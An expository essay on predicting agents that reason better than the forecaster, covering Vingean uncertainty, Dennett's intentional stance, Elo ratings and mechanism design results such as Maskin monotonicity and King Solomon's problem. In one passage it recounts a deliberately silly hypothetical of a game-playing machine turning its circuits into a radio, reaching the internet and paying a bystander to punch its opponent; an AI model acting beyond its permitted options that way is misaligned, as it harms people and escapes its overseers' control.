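# Predicting what a more capable agent will do from its objectives

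## What can be known about an agent that reasons better than you do?

People often have to forecast the behaviour of someone who understands a situation better than they do. A government that sells radio licences faces bidders who know far more about the telephone business than its officials do. An investor gives money to a manager because the manager is the better judge of companies. The forecaster usually knows roughly what the other party wants, but cannot reproduce the reasoning that will lead them to act. Two fields are relevant to how much the forecaster can still predict. Decision theory studies how a single agent chooses among options, and game theory studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices.

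The two fields share some vocabulary. An agent is anything that chooses among options in pursuit of an objective, so a person, a firm or a machine can be one. The objective is a ranking of outcomes, which theorists usually write as a utility function that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The agent's option set is everything it can do, including things nobody else has thought of. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to whatever it cannot observe, such as what other agents will do. A more capable agent has a larger option set, better information or a better way of finding good options.

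When two agents interact, the payoff from an option depends on what the other agent does. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and every morning each owner sets a high or a low price without seeing the other's. The first number in each cell is station A's profit for the day, and the second is station B's.

| | B sets a high price | B sets a low price |
|---|---|---|
| **A sets a high price** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
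| **A sets a low price** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B charges the high price, A earns 8 by charging the low price and 6 by charging the high one. If B charges the low price, A earns 3 by charging the low price and 1 by charging the high one. The low price is therefore a dominant strategy for A, the best choice whatever the other player does, and the same holds for B. Both players charging the low price is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by deviating alone. Many games have a Nash equilibrium but no dominant strategy. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road do well if both keep left and equally well if both keep right, so each needs a belief about which side the other will take before choosing.

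Someone may also have designed the rules of the game. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' moves or messages into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a winner and a price.

The petrol stations are easy to forecast. Anyone who can read the table can predict that both will choose the low price, and hiring a genius to run station A would not change the forecast, because the genius would also choose the low price. Forecasting is hard when the forecaster cannot work out the best option.

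### Predicting the result without the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A spectator who could predict Deep Blue's move in any position could play that move themselves, and so would play at least as well as Deep Blue. Ordinary spectators are much weaker players than that, so they can't predict all of its moves. Yet any of them could have predicted with great confidence that Deep Blue would beat the local club champion.

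This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online collection of explanations about AI, describes it as becoming more sure of a game's final outcome but less sure of the next move. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. An editor once rejected his idea for a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reported that other science-fiction writers had the same trouble and "felt an opaque wall across the future".

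Vinge's remark covers only the pessimistic half of the idea. The other half, that the result can be predictable even when the moves are not, comes from essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues for it with a thought experiment. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games of chess a year, looks at a position and assigns a probability to each move that Kasparov might make. A computer then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast on every turn is the same for the random player as for Kasparov, but Yudkowsky expects to beat the random player easily and lose badly to Kasparov.

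The same turn-by-turn forecasts can lead to opposite forecasts for the game because an improbable move indicates something different for each player. If the random player makes a move to which Yudkowsky gave one chance in a hundred, the move was chosen by chance and is probably as bad as it looks. Kasparov would make the same move only because he found it better than all the others, so it would probably be stronger than Yudkowsky realised. A forecaster with unlimited time could trace every line of play and build this into the probabilities for each move, but a real forecaster cannot, and has to hold the belief about the result separately.

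Calibration requires only that moves given, say, a 10% chance are played about one time in ten. Someone who knows nothing about chess and gives each of 37 legal moves a 1 in 37 chance is perfectly calibrated, but a player that chose its moves at random using those odds would be hopeless. One reader objected that a well-calibrated forecaster would give terrible moves no chance, so the random player would never make them, but calibration doesn't require this.

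Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a more everyday example. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the drive had started on the other side of town. One reader objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable end, yet people don't consider gravity intelligent. Another reader answered that the odds of a left or right bounce at each bumper are enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but that working out who will win Kasparov's game requires knowing that he is trying to win, not just the odds on each of his moves.

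The second reply was that there is nothing strange here. The owner of a thermostat set to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather. The temperature is steady because the thermostat turns the heating on and off as needed to keep it at 20°C. This seems right, and it makes the subject somewhat less mysterious. But the owner lacks facts about the weather, and could predict every time the heating turns on or off if someone supplied them. The chess spectator can already see the whole board but can't work out what follows from the position, and no further fact about it would help.

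*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result. However, a reader of Arbital's entry pointed out that anyone could in principle run Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and predict every move correctly. Doing so would take impossibly long, and the same method would let that person play as well as Deep Blue. The claim that the moves are unpredictable is therefore about what a forecaster can work out unaided in the time available.

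### An older idea: the intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett also began with a chess-playing computer and asked how an opponent might predict its moves. The opponent could trace the electricity through the circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or follow the program on the assumption that the machine works as designed, which he called the design stance. Even in 1971, the best chess programs had become too complicated for their own designers to predict in either way. The remaining option was to treat the machine as a rational opponent and ask what the best move would be, given its goals and information. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

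*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method for predicting what an agent will do by treating it as rational. The predictor works out what beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. In a typical chess position, this narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with some merit. The method works better for coarse predictions. Nobody can predict a stock trader's exact orders for the day, but an observer may be quite sure that the trader will not buy shares in utilities.

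Dennett's earlier paper also lists the ways in which the method fails. The forecaster may not know the machine's goals or information, these may not single out one best move, or the forecaster may be worse than the machine at finding good moves. The last case is Vinge's wall, which Vinge described two decades later. Dennett counted it among the reasons such predictions are precarious, and he was right about predictions of moves. Yudkowsky noticed that the same gap in skill that makes the machine's moves harder to predict also makes the result easier to predict.

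### How much confidence a lead in skill supports

Chess lets the forecaster put a number on this. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

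Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't use positions on the board, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can apply it. The International Chess Federation's official table (FIDE, 2023) differs slightly, giving 0.92 at 400 points and 1.0 for any lead above 735.

Actual results come close to these figures, though the favourites do slightly worse than the formula predicts. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas on 199 games, played between January 2022 and April 2023, in which players rated from 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5 per cent. The rating gap was more than 600 points in every game, for which the formula gives an expected score of at least 97 per cent,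 and many of the gaps must have been much wider. Sonas thinks that counting very large gaps as 500 or 600 points would match actual results better than an expected score of 100 per cent. Still, a forecaster who knew only the two ratings would have predicted the stronger players' total to within a few points.

This forecast assumes that both players are trying to win, because the ratings it uses summarise past games between people who were. If a grandmaster decides to let a nephew win, the 800-point lead is still there, but the 0.99 forecast no longer holds.

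The forecast also needs a game in which there is room to be better. Tic-tac-toe has none, because ordinary adults can learn to play it well enough that a superhuman intellect would have no advantage. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. In chess and Go, nobody has a full account of the best play, and a stronger player can keep finding moves that a weaker one would not have considered. Outside games, the gap can be wider. Arbital's example is an eleventh-century householder who wants a cool house. The householder would understand running river water over the walls, but could look at a drawing of an air conditioner and not recognise it as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

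Even the ceiling in tic-tac-toe holds only while the agent's options are limited to the nine squares. The same entry describes a hypothetical machine that turns its own circuits into a radio transmitter, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch the other player. The example is deliberately silly, but it correctly shows that a player may have more options than the moves listed in the rules.

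A surprising move is a sign of skill only if the forecaster has some independent reason, such as a rating, to think the player strong. An agent that searches where people seldom look can be hard to predict and still be less skilled than they are. Yudkowsky wrote that the more an opponent's move surprised him, the surer he became of losing. This is reasonable when the opponent is Kasparov, but against a beginner the same surprise should make him more confident of winning.

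### When more options help, and when they hurt

So far, greater capability has gone with better results for the agent that has it. This can be proved for an agent acting alone, at least when greater capability means more options. Let *S* be the option set, *T* a larger set that contains *S*, and *u*(*x*) the payoff from option *x*.

If *x*\* is the best option in *S*, then *x*\* is also in *T*. So the maximum of *u* over *T* is at least *u*(*x*\*), which is the maximum of *u* over *S*.

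The agent can always ignore the new options and do what it would have done before. The same is true of information that takes no resources to get, since the agent can ignore that too. The proof assumes that the agent picks the best option by its own objective and that searching the longer list uses no resources. If the agent judges options by mistaken beliefs, a new one may look better than *x*\* and turn out worse.

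This also assumes that *u*(*x*) stays the same when the option set grows. In a game it may not, because other players can see the new option and change their own behaviour. Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns 10, but a rival is considering entry. If the rival enters and the firm starts a price war, the rival loses 2 and the firm earns 1. If the firm shares the market instead, the rival earns 3 and the firm earns 4. If the rival stays out, it earns nothing.

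Suppose first that the incumbent can only fight, perhaps because it has signed contracts that commit it to very low prices if anyone enters. The rival would lose 2 by entering and gets nothing by staying out, so it stays out, and the incumbent earns 10. Now suppose the incumbent can also accommodate. Once the rival has entered, the incumbent earns 4 by accommodating and 1 by fighting, so it will accommodate. The rival can work this out beforehand, so it enters. The incumbent then earns 4, which is 6 less than it earned without the extra option, even though it used that option sensibly.

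The incumbent could announce that it will fight anyway. If the rival believed this and stayed out, neither would gain by deviating alone, so the larger game has a second Nash equilibrium in which the incumbent still earns 10. Game theorists usually discard this equilibrium because it depends on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out if the rival entered. The new option also hurts the incumbent only if the rival knows about it, since a rival that believed the incumbent could only fight would still stay out.

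Nobody worries that Deep Blue might suffer from having too many good moves, because chess is a game of pure conflict, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. By the same two-line argument, having more options cannot reduce the payoff that an agent in any game can guarantee itself, whatever the others do. In two-player games of pure conflict, that guarantee is also the equilibrium payoff. In the market, by contrast, the new option raised the incumbent's guaranteed payoff from 1 to 4 but lowered its actual payoff from 10 to 4. A forecaster who moves from chess to business, diplomacy or any other setting where the parties share some interests cannot assume that the more capable party will end up with more.

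### What the forecast leaves out

Even when the more capable agent achieves its objective, the forecast covers only the outcome. The airport passenger knows where the car will end up, but not whether the driver will take the motorway or back streets, or jump a red light on the way. The forecast does not cover this sort of harm, which can get worse as an agent pursues an imperfect objective harder.

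People who correctly identify a more capable agent's objective often mispredict how it will pursue that objective, because they assume it will use the methods they consider sensible. When AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played leading professionals, human observers knew it was trying to win, but they expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory. According to an account from the Future of Life Institute, AlphaGo placed no separate value on territory, and the professionals took some of its moves for mistakes.

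The larger gap is that somebody has to supply the objective. In chess the rules do so. Elsewhere, an objective helps a forecaster only if there are grounds for it besides the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Dennett showed how empty an objective inferred from behaviour alone can be with the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is always correct, but nobody learns anything from it, because whoever chose the belief and the desire already knew what the lectern would do. Dennett thought natural selection provided independent grounds for attributing objectives to living things, at least an interest in survival. Some means are also useful for so many different aims that a forecaster may expect them without knowing the aim.

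A mistake about an agent's objective is also worse when the agent is more capable. If the friend who is driving secretly wants the visitor to miss the flight, the friend's good knowledge of the city makes that more likely.

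## Which outcomes can a set of rules guarantee?

A forecaster who cannot work out what a better reasoner will do may still be able to write the rules. Officials selling a radio licence, for example, choose how the auction works. The rule-setter, whom economists call the designer, starts with a desired outcome and asks whether any set of rules, or mechanism, would lead the agents to it, whatever they turn out to prefer. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) called this the "engineering" side of economic theory.

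Theorists describe the designer's goal with a social choice rule, which specifies the outcome or outcomes the designer wants for each possible combination of the agents' preferences. Each combination is called a state. For example, if the rule is "Give the licence to the firm that values it most", a state is a list of what the licence is worth to each firm. The designer knows the rule but not the state, so the same mechanism has to work in every state.

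A mechanism partially implements the rule if, in every state, at least one equilibrium leads to an outcome the designer wants. Full implementation requires this of every equilibrium. If the rule accepts several outcomes in a state, Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, also requires that each result from some equilibrium. From partial implementation, a forecaster can conclude only that the agents would have no reason to leave the good equilibrium if they were in it. They might settle on a bad one instead, which full implementation rules out.

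### One agent faces a menu

With a single agent, every mechanism amounts to a menu of outcomes. Whether the mechanism is a form, an interview or a long negotiation under fixed rules, each way of going through it ends in some outcome. An agent that understands the procedure chooses the outcome it likes best from those it can reach.

Suppose a railway sells first-class and standard tickets to two types of passenger. A business traveller would pay up to 100 for first class and 60 for standard. A tourist would pay up to 50 for first class and 40 for standard. The railway can't tell them apart, and wants the business traveller in first class and the tourist in standard. The first-class fare is *F* and the standard fare is *S*.

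The tourist prefers standard if 40 − *S* ≥ 50 − *F*, so first class must cost at least 10 more than standard. The business traveller prefers first class if 100 − *F* ≥ 60 − *S*, so it can cost at most 40 more.

Any gap between the fares from 10 to 40 works, provided that neither passenger would rather stay at home. The railway cannot charge both passengers the most they would pay. At fares of 100 and 40, the business traveller would buy a standard ticket and gain 20. With the standard fare at 40, the first-class fare can be at most 80. At 80, the business traveller is indifferent between the two tickets, so this is only partial implementation. At fares of 78 and 39, each passenger strictly prefers buying the ticket meant for them.

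No fares can produce the opposite assignment, with the tourist in first class and the business traveller in standard. The tourist would choose first class only if it cost at most 10 more than standard, and the business traveller would choose standard only if first class cost at least 40 more.

The general condition has the same form. If *f*(*t*) is the outcome meant for type *t*, and *u*(*x*, *t*) is what outcome *x* is worth to that type, the rule is achievable exactly when

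*u*(*f*(*t*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*f*(*t*′), *t*) for every pair of types *t* and *t*′.

The condition is necessary because an agent of type *t* can always behave as type *t*′ would. It is sufficient because the designer can offer the agent the list of intended outcomes and let it choose.

The railway doesn't need to follow the passenger's reasoning to predict which ticket they will buy. A brilliant passenger who can buy only these two tickets does no better than an ordinary one who compares them correctly. If the fares were buried in a hundred pages of conditions, the prediction would be more reliable for the brilliant passenger, because an ordinary one might miss the best ticket.

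### Truthful reports

When there are several agents, a designer could consider endlessly many mechanisms. The revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard first stated in 1973, narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which each agent only reports its type. According to the principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which every agent reports truthfully and the outcomes are the same.

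The proof adds a clerk to the original mechanism. Each agent reports a type to the clerk, who plays the strategy that an agent of that type would have used. If everyone is truthful, the outcomes are the same as before. If an agent of type *t* could gain by reporting *t*′, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by playing the strategy of type *t*′. But the agents were in equilibrium, so no such gain existed.

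This makes it possible to prove that a goal cannot be achieved. If truthful reporting is not an equilibrium when the designer simply applies the rule to the reports, no negotiation or questionnaire will achieve the rule either.

The revelation principle doesn't rule out other equilibria besides the truthful one. In an example adapted from Serrano, two employees know whether a project needs plan A or plan B, and their manager doesn't. Each employee values the wrong plan at 2 and the right one at 1. The manager asks both which plan the project needs, follows their answer if they agree, and cancels the project if they don't, which leaves them with 0. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, since a lone liar gets 0 instead of 1. Lying together is also an equilibrium, and since it gives each employee 2, a manager who relied on the principle to predict truthful answers would be wrong.

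### Voting, and what payments add

The most secure forecasts use dominant strategies, because an agent that has one needs no beliefs about the others. Unfortunately, few voting rules provide them. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem with these conditions:

- the rule selects exactly one outcome in each state, without using chance;
- at least three different outcomes can win;
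- each voter may have any strict ranking of the outcomes.

If truthful voting is then a dominant strategy for everyone, the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

The Borda count looks reasonable, but it can reward a voter for misreporting their preferences. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins by 11 points to 10. If the third voter instead reports B, C, D, A, candidate A drops to 9 points and B wins. According to *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002), Borda knew of this weakness and meant the method only for "honest men".

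By the theorem, any non-dictatorial rule of this kind lets some voter in some state gain by misreporting, though people may not find such opportunities often. To predict whether that voter will misreport, a forecaster needs to know what the voter expects the others to do.

The theorem doesn't apply to majority voting between two candidates. A vote matters only when the other votes are tied, and then voters do best by choosing the candidate they prefer. Another way to avoid the theorem is to rule out some preferences in advance. Auctions do this by using money, which everyone can be assumed to want.

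In a second-price auction for a licence, each firm submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to a firm and the highest rival bid is *r*. If the firm wins, it pays *r* whatever it bid, so its bid affects only whether it wins. It wants to win when *r* is below 100 and lose when *r* is above 100, and a bid of 100 achieves both. Bidding the true value is therefore a dominant strategy. The seller can predict that the licence will go to the firm that values it most, without knowing any of the values or how the firms estimate their rivals' bids.

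William Vickrey proposed this auction in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to public decisions. Each person pays the net loss their report causes everyone else. Suppose three neighbours must decide whether to close their street to traffic. Two would gain 30 each and the third would lose 50, so closing it is worth 10 overall. If either of the first two had not taken part, the street would stay open, so each of them pays 20, the net loss that closing it causes the other two. Truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy, but the scheme collects 40, and returning the money to the neighbours could change their incentives. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that such schemes generally fail to balance their budgets.

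### The limit on Nash implementation

A designer who cannot find rules that give every agent a dominant strategy may settle for Nash equilibrium. This approach usually assumes that the agents know one another's preferences and the designer does not. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and their rankings of the fuels depend on how much weight they put on the future.

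| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice, best to worst** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| **Bob, best to worst** | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| **The authority wants** | oil | gas |

The authority could ask both consumers for the state and toss a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she would always report state 2, and Bob would always report state 1 because he prefers oil. The coin would decide every time. The authority does better by letting Alice choose a row and Bob a column of this table:

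| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, left is best for Bob whichever row Alice chooses, and Alice's best reply is top, so the outcome is oil. In state 2, bottom is best for Alice whichever column Bob chooses, and Bob's best reply is right, so the outcome is gas. The authority gets the fuel it wants in both states without learning which state it is in.

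This works because the authority's rule satisfies a condition now called Maskin monotonicity. If a monotonic rule accepts outcome *a* in one state, it must also accept *a* in any other state where *a* has not fallen in anybody's ranking. An outcome falls in a person's ranking when they come to prefer an alternative that they previously liked no better. In the energy example, oil falls behind coal and nuclear in Alice's ranking between state 1 and state 2, so the authority can stop wanting it.

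Maskin showed in 1977 that a mechanism can fully implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. The proof uses the menu again. Let *L*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) be the set of outcomes that agent *i* likes no better than *a* in state *s*.

1. If the mechanism works and the designer wants *a* in state *s*, some Nash equilibrium in that state produces *a*.
2. Hold everyone else's messages fixed. The outcomes that agent *i* can reach by changing its own message form a menu, *M*ᵢ. Since no deviation is profitable, *M*ᵢ lies inside *L*ᵢ(*a*, *s*).
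3. Let the state change to *s*′ without *a* falling in any ranking. Then *L*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) lies inside *L*ᵢ(*a*, *s*′) for every agent, and so does *M*ᵢ.
4. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium in *s*′, and they still produce *a*. Full implementation requires the designer to want *a* there too.

Monotonicity excludes some ordinary goals. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) describes a town that wants to build a bridge and charge households according to what the bridge is worth to them. In one state, it is worth 1 to every household. In another, it is worth 100 to the first household and still 1 to the rest. The plan chosen in the first state has not fallen in anyone's ranking in the second, so a monotonic rule must keep it and cannot charge the first household more.

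The weaker equilibrium concept also doesn't help a designer who wants a voting rule with a single winner. If voters can have any strict ranking and at least three candidates can win, the rule must still be dictatorial. The designer has more options when they accept several outcomes or know enough to rule out some preferences.

### A mechanism for almost every monotonic rule

Maskin also proved a near-converse. With at least three agents, a mechanism exists for every monotonic rule that satisfies no veto power. No veto power means that if all agents except perhaps one rank an outcome top, the designer must accept it. This condition holds whenever agents are dividing up something they all want more of, because no two agents rank the same division top.

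If there are only two agents and they report different states, the designer may be unable to tell which one is lying. With three or more, the designer can follow the majority and ignore a single dissenter. *Implementation Theory* (Palfrey, 1995) calls this the agreement mechanism. Because nobody can change the result alone, truth-telling is always an equilibrium, but so is every unanimous lie.

The mechanism in the usual proof of Maskin's theorem gives the dissenter just enough influence to keep the agents from settling on a lie. Each agent names a state, an outcome and a whole number, and three rules determine the result from these messages.

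- **Agreement.** If everyone names the same state, the same outcome and the number 0, and the designer wants that outcome in that state, they get it.
- **One dissenter.** If all but one agree in this way, the dissenter gets the outcome they named only if they would like it no better than the agreed one in the state that the others reported. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
- **Anything else.** The agent who named the highest number gets the outcome they named, with a fixed order of agents to settle ties.

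If everyone tells the truth, a dissenter can obtain only outcomes they like no better, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.

Suppose instead that everyone reports the same false state, leading to an outcome *a* that the designer would not want in the true state. By monotonicity, at least one agent must actually prefer some outcome *b* to *a*, even though they would like *b* no better than *a* if the report were true. That agent names *b* and gets it, so the lie is not an equilibrium. The designer can trust the objection because the agent would have gained nothing from it if the others had been honest.

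Under the other two rules, all the agents, or all but one, could get their favourite outcome by naming a high enough number, so there can be an equilibrium only if those agents already have their favourite. The no-veto-power condition then implies that the designer accepts the outcome.

The highest-number rule, known as an integer game, has attracted much criticism. In 1992 Matthew Jackson objected to mechanisms that remove unwanted behaviour by leaving the players with no best choice. If two agents want different outcomes, each would always do better by naming a higher number than the other, so there is no equilibrium. Real players would still have to name something, and the theorem doesn't cover what would happen then.

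Maskin and Sjostrom explain that Jackson proposed looking at bounded mechanisms. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in some cases. In a bounded mechanism, every dominated strategy is dominated by one that is itself undominated, so a player looking for improvements can find a strategy that has none. Maskin and Sjostrom also give a version of the canonical mechanism with a finite range of numbers, but show that it can have bad equilibria in which agents choose their messages at random. Maskin later modified the mechanism to remove these equilibria.

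Serrano defends integer games as a method of proof and says that simpler mechanisms are available for particular problems. This fairly defends the theorem, which is meant to identify the rules that some mechanism can implement. But a designer who intends to run the mechanism also needs a reason to think the agents will reach its equilibrium.

### King Solomon's problem

In the biblical story, two women claim the same baby and King Solomon must find out which is the mother. The true mother most wants to have the baby, but would rather the other woman had it than see it cut in half. The false mother would rather see it cut in half than let the other woman have it.

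| | If Ann is the mother | If Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's ranking** | Ann gets it, Beth gets it, cut | Ann gets it, cut, Beth gets it |
| **Beth's ranking** | Beth gets it, cut, Ann gets it | Beth gets it, Ann gets it, cut |

Solomon wants to give the baby to its mother, who is either Ann or Beth. Ann ranks the outcome "Ann gets the baby" first in both cases. Beth ranks it last if Ann is the mother and second if Beth is. The outcome therefore ranks no lower for either woman when Beth is the mother than when Ann is, so a monotonic rule that gives Ann the baby when Ann is the mother must also allow that outcome when Beth is. Solomon's rule does not, so no mechanism can fully implement it in Nash equilibrium.

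Solomon succeeded in the story by threatening to cut the baby in half and then giving it to the woman who protested. Serrano says Solomon cheated, because he announced one mechanism and changed it during play. If Beth, the other woman, had known that protesting would win her the baby, she would probably have protested too.

### Adding stages

Part of the difficulty is that Nash equilibrium allows empty threats, like the incumbent firm's price war. Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes them because it requires each player's plan to remain best from every point the game could reach. A designer can use this by having the agents move in turn.

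Moore and Repullo show how with two people who must divide a stock of two goods. In state C both are willing to trade one good for the other, while in state L both want the goods in fixed proportions. The designer wants one division in state C and another in state L. The first person always prefers the C division, so would like to report C whatever the truth. The mechanism has three stages:

1. The first person reports the state. A report of L gives the L division and ends the game.
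2. After a report of C, the second person can agree, which gives the C division, or challenge.
3. After a challenge, the first person chooses between two further divisions, *x* and *y*.

The designer picks *x* and *y* so that the first person prefers *x* to *y* in state C and *y* to *x* in state L. The second person prefers *y* to the C division in state L, but prefers the C division to *x* in state C. If the first person falsely reports C, the second challenges, knowing that the first will then choose *y*. The first person likes *y* less than the L division, and so tells the truth. If the report of C is true, a challenge would lead to *x*, so the second person agrees instead.

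The designer's rule in this example is not monotonic. If the two people had to commit to complete plans in advance, state L would have a second equilibrium, in which the first person reports C and plans to choose *x* if challenged, and the second does not challenge. In the sequential game that plan is an empty threat, because the first person would prefer *y* once challenged.

Moore and Repullo conclude that when there is a private good such as money, almost any rule can be implemented this way in at most three stages. They admit that their general mechanisms, unlike this one, have "unconvincingly rich" strategy sets. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, later worked out exactly which rules sequential mechanisms can implement.

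In 1989, Jacob Glazer and Ching-to Albert Ma applied the idea to a version of Solomon's problem in which the women can pay money. *Distributing Awards Efficiently* (Bag and Sabourian, 2004) describes their procedure. Suppose the baby is worth 100 to its mother and 60 to the other woman, and that both women, Ann and Beth, know this. Ann first says "mine" or "not mine". If she says "not mine", Beth gets the baby. If she says "mine", Beth can either let her keep the baby or challenge her. If Beth challenges, both women pay a small sum, say 5. Ann then makes a bid and pays it, and Beth does the same after seeing Ann's bid. The higher bidder gets the baby, and Beth wins a tie.

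If Ann is the mother, she can answer a challenge by bidding just over 60, which Beth will not match. Beth would lose her 5 for nothing, so she doesn't challenge. If Beth is the mother, she would match any bid that Ann could sensibly make, so after a challenge Ann would bid zero and Beth would win with a bid of zero. Ann can see that claiming the baby would cost her 5 and gain her nothing, so she says "not mine". In both cases the mother gets the baby and nobody pays anything.

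The procedure works partly because it allows payments. One possible outcome is that Beth gets the baby and pays 80. If Ann is the mother, Beth would rather let Ann have the baby free, but if Beth is the mother, she would rather pay. Beth therefore ranks "Ann gets it" above paying in the first case and below it in the second, so monotonicity is no longer an obstacle. But Maskin's mechanism needs three agents, while the sequential procedure works with two and without an integer game.

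Unwanted equilibria can be easy to overlook. Glazer and Ma also proposed a version for three or more claimants, in which everyone except the first claimant names a sum and the lowest sum becomes the price of a challenge. If the lowest sum is zero, the first claimant wins at once. Bag and Sabourian noticed that when two claimants name zero, neither can change the lowest sum alone, so the first claimant wins even if that claimant values the prize least. The corrected mechanism appeared fifteen years after the original.

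All of these procedures assume that the agents know a great deal about each other, though Perry and Reny's *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* requires only that the person who values the object most knows that they do, and that this is common knowledge. Moore and Repullo's mechanisms can fail when the agents are even slightly unsure of the state. In laboratory tests reported in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017), participants often lied even when they knew the state exactly.

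### Accepting a small chance of error

The designer can also avoid the monotonicity requirement by settling for a probability just below 1 of getting the right outcome, which economists call virtual implementation. Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, showed that this approach makes far more rules achievable.

Solomon's problem shows why. Suppose that when Ann is the mother, Solomon is content with a lottery in which Ann gets the baby with probability 98%, Beth gets it with probability 1%, and it is cut in half with probability 1%. In a second lottery, Ann still gets the baby with probability 98%, but it is cut in half with probability 2%. Ann prefers the first lottery if she is the mother, because she would rather Beth had the baby than see it cut, and the second if she is not. The first lottery therefore falls in Ann's ranking when Beth is the mother instead,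 so monotonicity allows Solomon to want a different outcome in that case.

The same trick works whenever preferences change at all. If every outcome has some chance of occurring, the designer can shift a little probability between two outcomes whose order has changed for some agent. A rule is ordinal if the designer wants different things in two states only when some agent's ranking differs between them. Every ordinal rule is virtually implementable if there are at least three agents who rank lotteries by expected utility and none is indifferent among all the outcomes. Serrano notes that a similar result holds for two agents, as in Solomon's case, if there is also an outcome that both consider bad.

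If each agent's ranking of the outcomes is the same in two states, the agents have the same reasons to act in both, so no mechanism can distinguish the states. For example, a designer who wants to give a concert ticket to whoever would enjoy it most cannot identify that person unless the strength of people's enjoyment affects some choice they make, such as how much they would pay.

The small chance of error also has to be real, so Solomon must be willing to cut the baby in half one time in a hundred. Ann gains only one percentage point of probability by objecting to a false report, and that gain shrinks as the chance of error does.

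Abreu and Matsushima found mechanisms that use no integer games and require no agreement on which equilibrium to play. In outline, the agents report the state many times, and each round of reports decides a small share of the final lottery. The agents also make an initial set of reports, which they have separate reasons to make truthfully, and whoever first departs from these pays a small fine. If a lie about the whole outcome could gain an agent 1,000 and the fine is 1, the designer might split the outcome into more than 1,000 parts, so that lying about one part gains less than the fine. No agent then wants to be the first to lie. Knowing this, the agents rule out a lie in the first round, then in the second, and so on to the end.

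Maskin and Sjostrom note that the argument may need many rounds of elimination. An agent must be able to follow the argument, expect the others to follow it, expect them to expect this, and so on. A very capable agent that doubts the others will follow it to the end might reasonably lie in a late round.

### Where cleverness makes no difference

These guarantees hold even against players who are cleverer than the designer, because the proofs cover every message the mechanism allows. The officials running a second-price auction do not need to predict a firm's strategy, because they can prove that no bid does better than the truthful one. They can do this because the designer chose a game simple enough to check, whereas nobody could do it for chess.

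The guarantee holds only if the agents behave as assumed. With dominant strategies, each agent only has to find its own best option, which a more capable agent is more likely to do. Nash equilibrium also requires each agent to predict the others correctly. Maskin and Sjostrom warn that a designer cannot simply choose whichever equilibrium concept gives the desired result. In experiments, even the labels on the strategies can affect what people do.

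The mechanism must also include every move the agents can make. Some sequential mechanisms deter lies by threatening to destroy something valuable, but the threat doesn't work if the agents expect to renegotiate afterwards and save it.

Secret agreements cause the same trouble even with dominant strategies. The two neighbours who each gain 30 from closing the street could agree to report 100 each. Neither report alone would then change the decision, so both would pay nothing instead of 20. The street would close even if the third neighbour stood to lose 90, which is more than the pair's combined gain of 60. Truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy for each neighbour separately, but the proof does not cover neighbours acting together.

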